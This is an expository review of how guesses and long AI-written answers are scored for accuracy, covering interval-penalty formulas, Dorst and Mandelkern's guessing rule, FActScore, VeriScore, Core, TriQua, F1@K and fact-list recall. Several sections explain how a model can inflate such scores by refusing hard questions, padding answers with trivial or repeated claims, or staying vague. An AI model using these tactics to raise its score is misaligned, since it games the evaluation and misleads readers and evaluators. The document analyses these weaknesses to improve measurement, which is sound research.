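For quantities such as dates and distances, a guess is often a range. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), ran three studies in which people ranked such estimates in order of preference. Their formula compares the true value t with a range that has midpoint m and width w:

penalty = |t − m| / w + α log w.

The first part is the distance from the midpoint to the truth, divided by the range's width. The second part grows as the range widens, and α sets its weight. The range with the lower penalty is better.

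The original data no longer exist, but Quillien and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 98 people. Each participant saw 20 questions with the correct answers and chose between the estimates of two imaginary research assistants. For the number of United Nations member states, which is 193, 76% of participants preferred the estimate "165 to 185" to "40 to 300", although only the wide range contains the right number. With α at 0.49, the value that fitted best, the narrow range has a penalty of 2.37 and the wide one 2.81. Across all the questions, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.915 with people's choices, slightly above the compression theory's 0.865.

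This is a problem for any rule that gives false answers no credit. Dorst and Mandelkern deliberately leave closeness to the truth out of their formula, which would rank "40 to 300" first. But the participants already knew the answers and had nothing at stake. Someone who relied on "165 to 185" to provide a seat for every member state would be eight seats short.

A preference for narrow ranges may also partly explain why people's ranges contain the answer less often than they expect. When researchers ask people for ranges that they are 95% sure contain the answer, only about half of the ranges do. Psychologists usually attribute this to cognitive limitations. But in work that Quillien and colleagues review, people given no target were right about as often as people aiming for 95%, so people are probably ignoring the target and giving the sort of range they would give in conversation.

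The choices of the 98 participants fitted best on the assumption that listeners take a range to be about 1.35 times as wide as the speaker's standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If the speaker's uncertainty follows a bell curve, a range of that width has about a 50% chance of containing the truth. A speaker who gives ranges of the width listeners expect will then be wrong about half the time without being overconfident. But this assumes that speakers judge their own uncertainty well, which is part of what is in dispute. And a person who asks for a range with a 95% chance of containing the truth, but gets one with a 50% chance, will still misjudge the risk.

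Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let participants make their answers as coarse as they liked. Those who knew little still often gave answers that fell below their own standard of confidence, because any safer answer would have been too uninformative. A "don't know" option let them avoid giving an answer that was either too uncertain or too uninformative. Some rash guesses may therefore occur because the format doesn't allow people to abstain.

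### Disputes over the formula

The philosopher Mattias Skipper agrees that good guesses balance truth against content, but he thinks Dorst and Mandelkern measure content badly because their scores depend on the number of options. Suppose that J = 5, so that naming the favorite is the best guess in the five-horse race. If eight horses with the same combined 22% chance replace the last three, the favorite alone beats "one of the top two" only if J exceeds 1.3^10, or about 13.8. The guesser should therefore switch to naming the top two horses, even though neither horse's chances have changed.

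A related problem arises when the options are equally likely. With J = 4, "heads" and "heads or tails" are equally good guesses about a coin toss, but the best guess about a die roll includes four of the six numbers. Skipper thinks there should be a neutral attitude to risk that makes all guesses equally good whenever the options are equally likely.

As Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, explain, Skipper replaces the share of options ruled out with log(n/c), where n is the number of options and c is the number that the guess keeps. The expected value becomes

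P × (n/c)^x, where x = log J.

Changing n now multiplies every score by the same amount, so adding outsiders doesn't change the order of the scores. When x = 1, every guess about a coin or a die is worth 1.

The two measures differ widely on questions with many possible answers, which are common in biographies. The writer in the earlier example is certain of a chemist's birth year but only 90% sure of the day. The year alone rules out 99% of the century's days, so giving the day adds almost nothing to the share ruled out. Under Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, the writer should give only the year unless J exceeds about 39,000. Under Skipper's, the writer should give the day once J exceeds about 1.02, because the day narrows the remaining dates by a factor of 365.

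Dorst and Mandelkern defend letting the number of options have some effect on how specific a good guess should be. They think people would be more inclined to name both Yale and Harvard if 32 unlikely schools replaced Stanford and NYU, because the pair would then stand out. They also allow J to vary between questions. That may be enough for the law school example, but it is hard to see why anyone should need a J of 39,000 to give a birthday.

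Skipper's formula has its own drawback, which is that people can't name as many options as they like. If three horses have chances of 50%, 26% and 24%, no value of J makes "one of the top two" the best guess. Skipper accepts this because it is strange to include one of two almost equal horses and leave out the other. For the box with three green and three yellow balls, few people named just one of those colors along with red, which gives Skipper some support.

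Linnemann and Azhar allow any guess unless another is at least as probable and at least as specific, and better on one of the two, so they don't have to choose between the formulas. In the horse race this permits all five answers in the table, and the choice among them depends on the guesser's circumstances. Their account needs fewer assumptions, but it can't explain what is wrong with an empty answer, because it always allows "one of the five", which no guess can beat on probability.

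They also point out that a permissible guess may still be poor if the guesser could easily have done better. Someone who has no idea how many penguins would fit in a kitchen can estimate how many fit in a shoebox, how many shoeboxes fit in a moving box and how many moving boxes fit in the kitchen, then multiply the three estimates. A vague answer may therefore be right for the evidence a person has now and still result from too little thought.

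Teague's *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* raises a problem for letting guesses depend on the question. A person who is asked where Latif will go may guess Yale, but if asked whether he will go to Yale, the same person should guess that he won't, which is 62% likely. Holguín, like Dorst and Mandelkern, replies that the two guesses answer different questions, so both can be reasonable. But people often settle a large question by working through smaller ones, as in Twenty Questions. Someone wondering where Latif will go might sensibly start by asking whether he will go to Yale. After guessing that he won't, they could hardly finish by guessing Yale. Teague leaves the puzzle unsolved, but adds that they can't have overlooked the change of question, because they asked both questions themselves.

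The probabilities behind the two guesses, 38% and 62%, are consistent. The guesses conflict only when the guesser presents them as flat statements. But long answers consist largely of flat statements, and they address many questions without listing them. A writer who made the best guess on each question separately could state in one paragraph that a chemist was born in Lyon and in another that she was not.

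### What a vague answer implies

A guess also affects what listeners think the speaker knows. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people interpret one another by assuming that speakers are trying to cooperate. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires and no more. Under his maxim of quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. In Grice's example, a person planning a trip through France asks someone where a friend lives and is told "somewhere in the south of France". The answer is less specific than the traveler needs, so the traveler concludes that the speaker doesn't know which town.

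Dorst and Mandelkern argue that people often state their best guess, as when someone says "He'll end up at Yale", although on many accounts of conversation speakers must be certain of what they assert. If they are right, specific answers are harder to interpret, because a listener can't tell from the sentence alone whether the speaker knows or is guessing.

People draw conclusions from how much a speaker says. Quillien and colleagues showed 36 participants a guess and two boxes and asked which box the speaker had been looking at. The average answers had a correlation of 0.81 with predictions based on earlier participants' guesses. Participants drew strong conclusions even from a guess that named all four colors, which was certain to be true of either box. The published version of the paper, *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* (Quillien, Bramley and Lucas, 2025),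 gives a similar example, in which saying "any country might win" the World Cup wrongly suggests that the speaker thinks all the countries have about the same chance.

A vague answer can therefore mislead people without containing a false claim. If a biography says only that a chemist was born "in Europe", readers will infer that the writer doesn't know the country. They will be misled if the writer knew the town and left it out to be safe, but not if the writer had no more specific evidence.

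## Counting true claims

Levi's rule and the guessing formulas need a list of possible answers, which a request for a biography doesn't provide, so researchers who score biographies count claims instead. This became standard practice with *FActScore* (2023), in which Min, Krishna and colleagues asked three commercial models for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each answer into claims, and human annotators corrected the lists. Other annotators then compared every claim with English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant.

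FActScore splits answers into individual claims because a single sentence can contain both supported and unsupported ones. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of those sentences mixed the two kinds. An answer's FActScore is the percentage of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and a model's score is the average over its answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%.

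Min and colleagues chose to define "supported" relative to a source that readers trust, so a supported claim isn't necessarily true. They used biographies partly because Wikipedia covers people well. But when they examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI that annotators had rejected, seven didn't contradict any single sentence on the Wikipedia page. Annotators had rejected these after reading the whole page, often because it didn't mention something that it should have mentioned if the claim were true. One was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to various charities, which is vague and could easily be true, but Wikipedia doesn't mention it. So even a vague claim can be rejected if the source contains nothing that supports it.

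Human checking cost about $4 per answer, so they also built several automated versions. For each of the three models, some version came within two points of the human score, but no single version did so for all three. The version closest to the human score for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI.

### Refusals and short answers

FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. ChatGPT refused 14.2% of the requests for biographies and InstructGPT only 0.5%. If refusals counted as zero, ChatGPT would score 50.0% and InstructGPT 42.3%, so about half of ChatGPT's 16-point lead would disappear. Zero is probably too harsh, since a refusal is better than an invented biography. But leaving refusals out means a model can raise its average a lot by refusing the hard cases, since ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

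Keeping an answer short also raises its score, because claims near the end of an answer were less accurate than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues warn that the score penalizes neither frequent refusals nor short answers, and they recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims next to it. For example, in one automatic version of the score, GPT-4 got 59.9% and ChatGPT 60.4%, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per answer and ChatGPT 37. A typical GPT-4 biography therefore had about 36 supported claims and 24 unsupported ones, against 22 and 15 for ChatGPT. Some readers would prefer the longer biography and others the one with fewer errors, but they couldn't see this trade-off from the scores alone.

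*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the FActScore software can apply a length penalty so that an answer with one correct claim doesn't score 100%. By default, the software lowers the score of any answer with fewer than 10 claims, according to the instructions reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. This is only a partial remedy, because it would penalize the three-claim biography of the chemist but not the vague one, which has 20 claims.

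The percentages also depend heavily on which models do the scoring. In OpenFActScore, Lage and Ostermann replaced the commercial models with open ones, using Olmo to split the answers and Gemma to check the claims. GPT-4's biographies scored 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% in the two original automatic versions. The ranking of the ten models compared hardly changed, and the correlation with both original versions was above 0.99. FActScore is therefore much better at ranking models of very different quality than at estimating how much of an answer is false. The ranking is uncertain when models are close, since the two original versions rank GPT-4 and ChatGPT in opposite orders.

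### Counting only what can be checked

FActScore suits biographies because almost every sentence in them states a fact. Other long answers also contain advice, opinions and comparisons, but SAFE, a successor to FActScore that checks claims with Google Search, still extracted everything, including "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number".

*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) counts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as a time or place. The model that extracts the claims reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace pronouns with names. The system then searches Google for each claim and counts it as supported only if the results support every part. Three annotators compared the extracted claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. One complaint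 was that SAFE split a remark about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place".

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. VeriScore's final score also takes into account how many supported claims an answer contains, but its precision component counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found 176 supported, nine contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Precision was therefore 55%, although the search results contradicted fewer than 3% of the claims. Many of the inconclusive claims may also be false, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that search results often can't settle the matter.

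Some claims were inconclusive because they were too general, such as one that mentioned "a systematic review" in a 2019 journal without identifying the review. Others required expert knowledge or reasoning across many documents to verify. The claims that passed resembled sentences from an encyclopedia. A model can therefore score higher by stating familiar facts and avoiding analysis.

### One claim or five

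"She was born in London in 1912" can count as one claim or two, or three if "she was born" counts separately. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) split "Song Kang-ho was born in Gongju, South Korea in 1967" into five claims: that he was born, that this happened in Gongju, that it happened in South Korea, that it happened in 1967, and that Gongju is in South Korea.

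The table gives the precision of such a sentence if some of its details were wrong.

| How the sentence is split | Claims | Only the year is wrong | Year, town and country are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a whole | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Place and year | 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Five claims | 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

In the last case, the writer knows nothing about the man's birth but still scores 0.40, because the claims that the man was born and that Gongju is in South Korea are certain to be true.

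Wanner and colleagues applied seven splitting methods to the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 models. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FActScore from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest score came from a method based on grammatical analysis, which produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Only 86% of its claims followed from the original sentences, so the models lost credit for the splitter's mistakes. GPT-4 ranked first with FActScore's own splitting, nine points ahead of Alpaca 65B, but third with this method, behind Alpaca 65B.

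The other six methods gave averages between 33.0% and 35.3%. The methods that produced the fewest and the most claims both averaged 33.0%, so finer splitting doesn't necessarily raise the score. It adds near-empty claims, which are almost always true, but it can also turn one false statement into several false claims.

Wanner and colleagues rate a splitting method by how many claims per biography the original sentences support. Their own method does best, with 42.3 supported claims against 31.7 for FActScore's. This count is a good test of whether a method adds information that isn't in the original sentence, but it also rewards near-empty claims, which always follow from the sentence. The worked examples that guide their method include "She has work" and "He studied".

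### Repeating the obvious

Near-empty claims are a bigger problem when a model uses them to raise its score. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden can get perfect precision by writing "Biden is a human" ten times.

Jiang and colleagues trained two small models, Mistral-7B and the much older GPT-2, to write trivial or repetitive biographies. The trivial biographies state that a person exists, has a name and can breathe. The repetitive ones repeat one easy fact in different words. The table compares the biographies' FActScores with and without Core, the repair that Jiang and colleagues propose.

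| Model and style | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2 scores far higher with uninformative claims than Mistral does with a normal biography. Repetition raises GPT-2's score less, probably because a model has to get at least one fact about a person right before it can repeat it.

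Core works between splitting and checking, and selects the claims that will count. It starts from a short list of statements that are true of almost anyone with a biography. Jiang and colleagues used nine, including that the person exists, breathes and is famous. A language model estimates the probability p of each claim given each of these statements, and the claim's weight is

weight = the smallest value of −log p, less a small constant.

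A claim that is 99% likely given one of the statements has a weight of about 0.01 before the deduction, and a claim that is at most 5% likely given any of them has a weight of about 3. The deduction gives the most obvious claims a negative weight, so Core drops them.

Core then chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. Paraphrases imply each other, so only one can count. If an answer contains both "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969", Core keeps the second, which has more weight. A fixed share of the chosen claims must also follow from the sentences they came from, which limits the splitter's mistakes. The score is the ordinary precision of the chosen claims.

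In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues took normal biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. Under plain FActScore, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals after fewer than ten added sentences, but with Core they never did.

The protection was weaker in some fields. On geographical topics, Mistral's trivial answers still scored 53.7% with Core, compared with 78.3% for its normal answers. On medical questions, Core lowered the score for trivial answers from 83.6% to 4.2%, but it also lowered the score for normal answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues did not have people check which claims Core removed, so it is unclear whether the 12-point drop for normal answers was justified.

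### What Core lets through

All these tests used trivial or repetitive answers. An answer can also lack detail without being trivial, like the vague biography of the chemist. The claim that she was born in Europe in the first half of the twentieth century doesn't follow from her being a famous person who breathes, so Core gives it a positive weight. Core would replace it with a more specific claim if the answer contained one, but a consistently vague answer doesn't. Jiang and colleagues note that Core selects even a fairly uninformative claim if it doesn't conflict with the others.

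After Core chooses the claims, each one counts equally toward precision, whatever its weight. The short biography still scores 1.00, and so does the vague one if none of its 20 claims implies another. The detailed biography scores at most 0.80 if Core keeps all the detailed claims.

Core stops only some padding. A list of things that are true of everyone doesn't include "Polymers are large molecules," but Core can also use a relevance check, which gives a claim zero weight if the sentence it came from is irrelevant as a whole. A sentence about irrelevant chemistry would fail this check, but "She was born in Lyon, a city in France" would pass, so the claim that Lyon is a city in France could still count.

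Core can even increase the incentive to be vague. Suppose a writer is certain that the chemist was born in 1921 and 60% sure that the day was March 5. If the splitter turns the full date into one claim about the year and another about the exact date, the expected precision of the two is 0.80. Core keeps only the exact date, because it implies the year. The writer then gets no partial credit for a correct year with the wrong day, and expected precision falls to 0.60. If the writer gives only the year, precision is 1.00 with or without Core. Leaving out the day therefore raises expected precision by 0.20 under plain FActScore and by 0.40 with Core.

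### Credit for part of a claim

VeriScore has a similar effect because a claim fails if any part of it lacks support. Suppose the detailed biography, with 16 true claims out of 20, correctly says the chemist was born in Lyon, and the writer adds a birth year that is 90% likely to be right. VeriScore would still count one claim, which is now less likely to pass, so expected precision falls from 0.80 to 0.795. Adding a detail to an existing claim cannot raise precision unless the detail helps the search find evidence. If the year counted as a separate claim, expected precision would rise to about 0.805.

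*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) counts details separately but checks them in context. It divides the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments" into a core statement about the population and two qualifiers, the date and the exclusion. The checking model checks all three together and marks any words that are wrong. If only the date is wrong, the sentence scores 2/3, whereas VeriScore would give it 0. TriQua also counts a repeated core statement or qualifier only once.

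This makes a fairly certain detail worth including, but vagueness still has an advantage, because adding a detail that is less likely to be true than the answer's average claim lowers expected precision. Partial credit can also be too generous. If a model said France had 90 million people but got the date and the exclusion right, the checker would mark only the number wrong, and the sentence would again score 2/3, even though the date and the exclusion are of little use without the right number.

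On 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore data, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the checking model. VeriScore's differed by 8.7 to 9.0 points. When Liu and colleagues made TriQua judge each claim as a whole, its average error rose to between 9.2 and 10.1 points, so partial credit brings it closer to the human scores. But the human annotators had split the biographies into small facts and counted each one, which should favor a method that gives partial credit, whether or not readers would judge the biographies that way.

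Claims still have no standard size. From the same 200 long GPT-4 answers, VeriScore extracted about 53 claims per answer, while RefChecker, which uses simple three-part statements, extracted about 26. TriQua produced about 76 core statements and qualifiers per answer before removing repeats.

Splitting claims into parts is also sometimes less accurate than checking them whole. When Liu and colleagues tested short claims that came with their evidence, a model that judged each claim whole did slightly better than TriQua with one checking model (86.2 against 85.9 on a combined measure of accuracy) and clearly better with another (87.6 against 83.5). TriQua was too strict because it rejected a whole claim if any part was rejected. For long answers, splitting is still useful because it locates the errors and gives credit for the rest.

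TriQua measures only precision. Liu and colleagues left out coverage because measuring it means either deciding how many claims a complete answer needs or listing the facts it should contain, and they consider both subjective.

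## Adding coverage to precision

The simpler way to measure coverage is to choose how many true claims a good answer needs, as F1@K does. Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with LongFact and SAFE. LongFact is a set of 2,280 prompts, written by GPT-4, that ask for long factual answers on 38 topics. SAFE checks those answers. According to Song and colleagues, it uses a language model to remove vague references from the extracted claims and drop those that aren't relevant enough to check, then searches for evidence.

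Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *MAD-Fact* that SAFE agreed with crowdsourced annotators 72% of the time. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. But Song and colleagues point out that this test used only biographies from the FActScore data, so it provides little evidence of SAFE's accuracy on LongFact's other topics.

### Enough true claims

With S supported claims out of T, factual precision is again S/T. F1@K combines it with recall:

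recall = the smaller of S / K and 1,

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so perfect precision can't make up for very low recall. An answer with no supported claims scores 0, so a refusal scores the same as an entirely false answer. A model can never raise its score by declining to answer.

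The table gives F1@K for the four biographies of the chemist, with three values of K.

| Answer | K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Short | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Vague | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Padded | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Padded, without its filler | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

F1@K penalizes short answers but not vague or padded ones. With K = 20, the short answer's three claims give it a recall of 0.15, so it drops from joint first place to last. The vague answer has 20 supported claims and gets a perfect score, and the padded answer reaches full recall with the help of its filler. Both still score higher than the detailed answer.

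Relevance filtering removes padding before the claims are counted. A model compares each claim with the prompt and removes those that don't help to answer it. The padded answer then has 12 supported claims out of 16 and scores 0.67, below the detailed answer. The vague answer still scores highest because all its claims are relevant. For example, anyone who asks for a biography wants to know where the person studied, and "she studied at a university" partly answers that. Filtering can also remove claims that are worth checking, as Song and colleagues found with SAFE's relevance check.

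F1@K also makes guessing more attractive than precision does. As long as S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (T + K).

Adding a claim with probability p of being true raises the expected score if p is greater than S/(T + K), which is half the current score. For the detailed answer with K = 20, the threshold is 40%. Adding a date that the writer is 50% sure of would raise the expected score from 0.80 to about 0.805 but lower expected precision from 0.80 to about 0.79. Once an answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise further, and a new claim helps only if it raises precision.

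As with precision, making a claim less specific never lowers the expected score if the number of claims stays the same. So a model can score well by guessing freely until it has K supported claims, but it can score even better by making 20 claims that are almost certain to be true.

### How much the reader wants

K stands for how much a reader wants to know. Someone who needs a quick introduction to the chemist might set K to 5, while someone writing her obituary might set it to 60. The same detailed answer scores 0.89 for the first reader and 0.40 for the second. The best answer can also change. With K = 60, the padded answer beats the vague one because it has more supported claims.

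The choice of K affects published results just as much. In the LongFact results that *HalluLens* (2025) summarizes, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. *FactAlign* (2024) uses K = 100 and, like SAFE, adds a line to each prompt asking for as many details and examples as possible. This makes a large K fairer, because the model has been told that the reader wants a long answer.

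Song and colleagues instead set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, calculated separately for each kind of prompt. It ranged from 11 for everyday ChatGPT conversations to 32 for LongFact. About half the answers contain at least K claims, so K can't be an upper limit on what there is to say. An answer with K supported claims still gets full recall, however much it leaves out. K also depends on which models are compared, so adding a few long-winded ones raises it and lowers the recall of every shorter answer.

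Jafari and colleagues object that the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question and the level of detail requested, and can't be inferred from models' answers. If every model leaves out the same things, the median falls. *Only Say What You Know* also uses a median but counts only supported claims, which gives a lower K for the same answers. Two papers can therefore report different F1@K scores for the same model on the same prompts.

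A fixed K also penalizes concise models. Song and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The version that wrote about 16 sentences per answer scored 56.0 on average, while the one that wrote about nine scored 43.5. They attribute the lower score to shorter answers, and consider it debatable whether longer answers should always be preferred.

### Lists of facts

Even a well-chosen K sets only the number of true claims expected, and any true claims count toward it. The alternative is to compare an answer with a list of reference facts, the facts it should contain. Recall is then the share of the list that the answer covers. Unlike S/K, this comparison also shows which facts are missing.

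The difficulty is choosing a source for the list of facts. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built lists for 1,096 prompts in two ways. For 649 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, the lists contain claims from the answers of four leading models that a web search supported. For 447 questions from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics, they contain facts extracted from answers that readers had voted for. GPT-4o covered 77% of the facts on the lists built from model answers and 17% of those on the Reddit lists.

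GPT-4o had an unfair advantage on the first kind, because it was one of the four models that wrote the lists. This explains only a small part of the gap, since Mistral-123B, which did not help write them, covered 67% and 17%. The likelier explanation, which Liu and colleagues also favor, is that models tend to mention the same things, while people's answers are more varied. A recall of 70% may therefore reflect a model's similarity to other models more than the completeness of its answers.

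In one example from their tests, Llama 3.1 70B was asked why English isn't the official language of the United States when all its official documents are in English. It replied that English is the most widely used language but that the country has no official one. Every claim was true, so the reply's precision was 100%. Its recall was 34%, because it gave none of the reasons on the list, such as concerns about discrimination and civil rights.

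Making a list of facts still requires deciding how much a reader wants. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, extract facts from source documents, have a model rate their relevance from 1 to 5, and keep those rated at least 3.5. A rating of 3 means a fact could appear in an extended answer but isn't needed in a concise one. Dejl and colleagues intend users to set the threshold themselves, and users who lower it to 3 are asking for a longer answer, much as if they had raised K.

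Recall also depends on how finely the reference facts are divided. Dejl and colleagues scored the same answers to everyday questions with two of their methods. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, had a recall of 0.83 when a model listed what the answer covered and missed, but 0.71 when the method first turned the documents into questions and answers. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the second method's longer, more finely divided lists. Reference facts have no standard size either, so a recall score means little without the list of facts used to calculate it.

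### Weighting facts by importance

A plain list of facts gives each fact equal weight, as factual precision does. Three recent methods try to correct this by weighting the facts differently. One takes its weights from a model's ratings, another from a model's labels, and the third from how often several models mention a fact.

Jafari and colleagues compile a list of facts from retrieved documents, then have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps to answer the question) and salience (how central it is to the topic). They rescale both ratings to between 0 and 1 and, in their main version, add them to get the fact's importance. Weighted recall is the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of the list. A fact with top ratings has an importance of 2, while one rated 3 for relevance and 1 for salience has an importance of 0.5, so leaving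 out the first lowers weighted recall four times as much.

The models tested covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list of reference facts. Writing more did little to improve coverage. On LongFact, with all facts weighted equally, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for each reference fact and GPT-4o-mini about five. Gemini's recall was slightly higher (44.4% against 42.6%), but its precision was 10 percentage points lower (28.6% against 38.6%). Some of the extra claims evidently repeated facts already covered or concerned things that weren't on the list.

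The weakness is in the retrieval. On biographies, the best model had a precision of only 14.1%, whereas human annotators had given InstructGPT, a much older model, 42.5% on the same 183 people. Most of the rejected claims were missing from the retrieved passages rather than contradicted by them. The passages probably leave out a lot, so the lists of reference facts drawn from them probably do too. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that poor retrieval can distort recall, and they didn't check the ratings against human judgments.

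*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) uses labels instead of ratings. GPT-4o labels each claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important for the question, whether or not the claim is true. For recall, it also lists facts from documents supplied with the question and labels each as vital or okay. The VITAL metrics count only the vital claims and facts.

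To test them, Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then make two altered copies of each answer, one that left out the most important piece of information and one that falsified it. For example, an answer about the number of planets might lose the word "eight" or have it changed to "nine". The table shows the average scores, in percent, for questions with a single correct answer.

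| Score | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall, all listed facts | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Recall, vital facts only | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |

FActScore barely changes when an answer no longer answers the question. Precision on vital claims barely changes either, because it only scores claims the answer makes, but recall on vital facts falls by almost half. For falsified answers, precision on vital claims falls by 24 points, compared with 6 for FActScore.

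The labels work much less well for open-ended requests such as biographies. Precision on vital claims fell by 7 points when the key fact was false, compared with 5 for FActScore. Wanner and colleagues also tried flagging any answer that missed at least one vital fact. This flagged 91% of the open-ended answers with the key fact removed, but also 87% of the originals, so the flag barely separates the two. They explain that the model labels many claims as vital because nobody has established whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation. It labels about 11 of 29 claims as vital per open-ended answer, compared with four of 22 for single-answer questions. They leave open where numerical weights should come from, and suggest that this depends on users' preferences and the kind of question.

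GPT-4o also wrote the answers, altered them and judged them, so the tests show that it can usually find an error in information it rates as important. Readers might rate different information as important.

Ning and colleagues weight each claim by how many of three strong models make it. They ask GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus the same question, split the answers into claims and merge those that mean the same. Claims that appear in all three answers get a weight of 4, those in two get 3, and those in only one get 2. They call this a pyramid, with the most widely shared claims at the top. To check the answers they are scoring, they have three copies of a model, in different roles such as critic and news author, debate whether each claim is true.

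They scored nine models on 250 LongFact prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest weighted precision, 0.908, but the lowest recall, 0.249, and came last overall. GPT-4 Turbo came first, with a precision of 0.877 and a recall of 0.445. So this score, like F1@K, keeps a model from ranking first by giving little information.

Two people also rated the models' answers to 50 of the prompts, and their ratings correlated with the weighted scores at 0.701. The reported p-value of 0.036 fits a correlation across nine points, so each point is probably one model's average. With so few points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Ning and colleagues don't report how well an unweighted score matches the ratings, so there is no evidence that the weights helped.

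Frequency is a doubtful guide to importance in any case. That a person was born gets mentioned more often than what they discovered is worth, and a common misconception could appear in all three answers and get the highest weight. The recall formula has a further problem:

recall = total weight of the answer's true claims / (γ × total weight of the reference claims), up to a maximum of 1.

Here γ is the share of the list that earns full recall, and Ning and colleagues use 1 and 0.8. The numerator adds up the weights of the answer's own claims, not those of the reference claims it covers. If the reference claims have a total weight of 29, an answer that states one top-level fact in four ways could collect 16 of those 29 points, unless an earlier step removed the repeats. In effect, this is S/K with weights and a separate K for each question. It improves on using one K for all questions, but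 it does not measure how much of the list an answer covers.

### Whether a vague claim covers a specific fact

Suppose the list gives the chemist's birth as March 5, 1921, in Lyon, and an answer gives it only as the first half of the twentieth century, in Europe. The matching rule determines whether the answer gets credit, and therefore whether scoring against the list penalizes vague answers.

Dejl and colleagues count a fact as covered only if a claim in the answer implies it. The claim that someone was born in Europe doesn't imply that they were born in Lyon, so it gets no credit for that fact. Jafari and colleagues similarly tell their judge to count a fact as covered only if someone who had read nothing but the answer's claims would be confident that the fact was true, so claims that are merely compatible with it don't count.

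"Born in Lyon" covers "born in France", but not the reverse, so an answer must be at least as specific as the list to earn credit. Extra detail, such as the exact day when the list gives only the year, does not raise recall. Jafari and colleagues reduce the risk that the list will lack such detail by telling the model that extracts the facts to keep dates and names and to avoid general statements that would apply to many things.

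With such a rule, a list can reverse the ranking of the example answers. Suppose the list contains the correct versions of the 20 facts that the detailed answer tried to state. The detailed answer covers 16 of them and still scores 0.80 when recall and precision are combined. The vague answer covers none and scores 0. If the padded answer's 12 useful truths are all on the list, it scores 0.72, and more filler could not raise its score above 0.75, because filler can raise precision but not recall.

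A score of 0 is too low for the vague answer, which does tell the reader something. One remedy is to give partial credit. AutoNuggetizer, which Wanner and colleagues use to compare answers with lists of facts, can mark a fact as supported, partially supported or not supported, but they chose its strict score, which gives no credit for partial support. Another remedy is to list facts at several levels of detail. Dejl and colleagues merge two facts only if each implies the other, so "born in Lyon" and "born in France" can both stay on the list, and an answer that names only the country covers one of the two. But both facts are listed only if the source documents state both, so the amount of partial credit depends largely on what the sources happen to include.

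*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) uses the strictest rule, under which a claim must mean the same as one on the list. It studies tasks in which a model must write a text using only the claims it is given, so adding a detail is an error, just as omitting one is. The rule would be too strict for an ordinary biography, since it would reject "born in Lyon on March 5, 1921" as a match for "born in Lyon".

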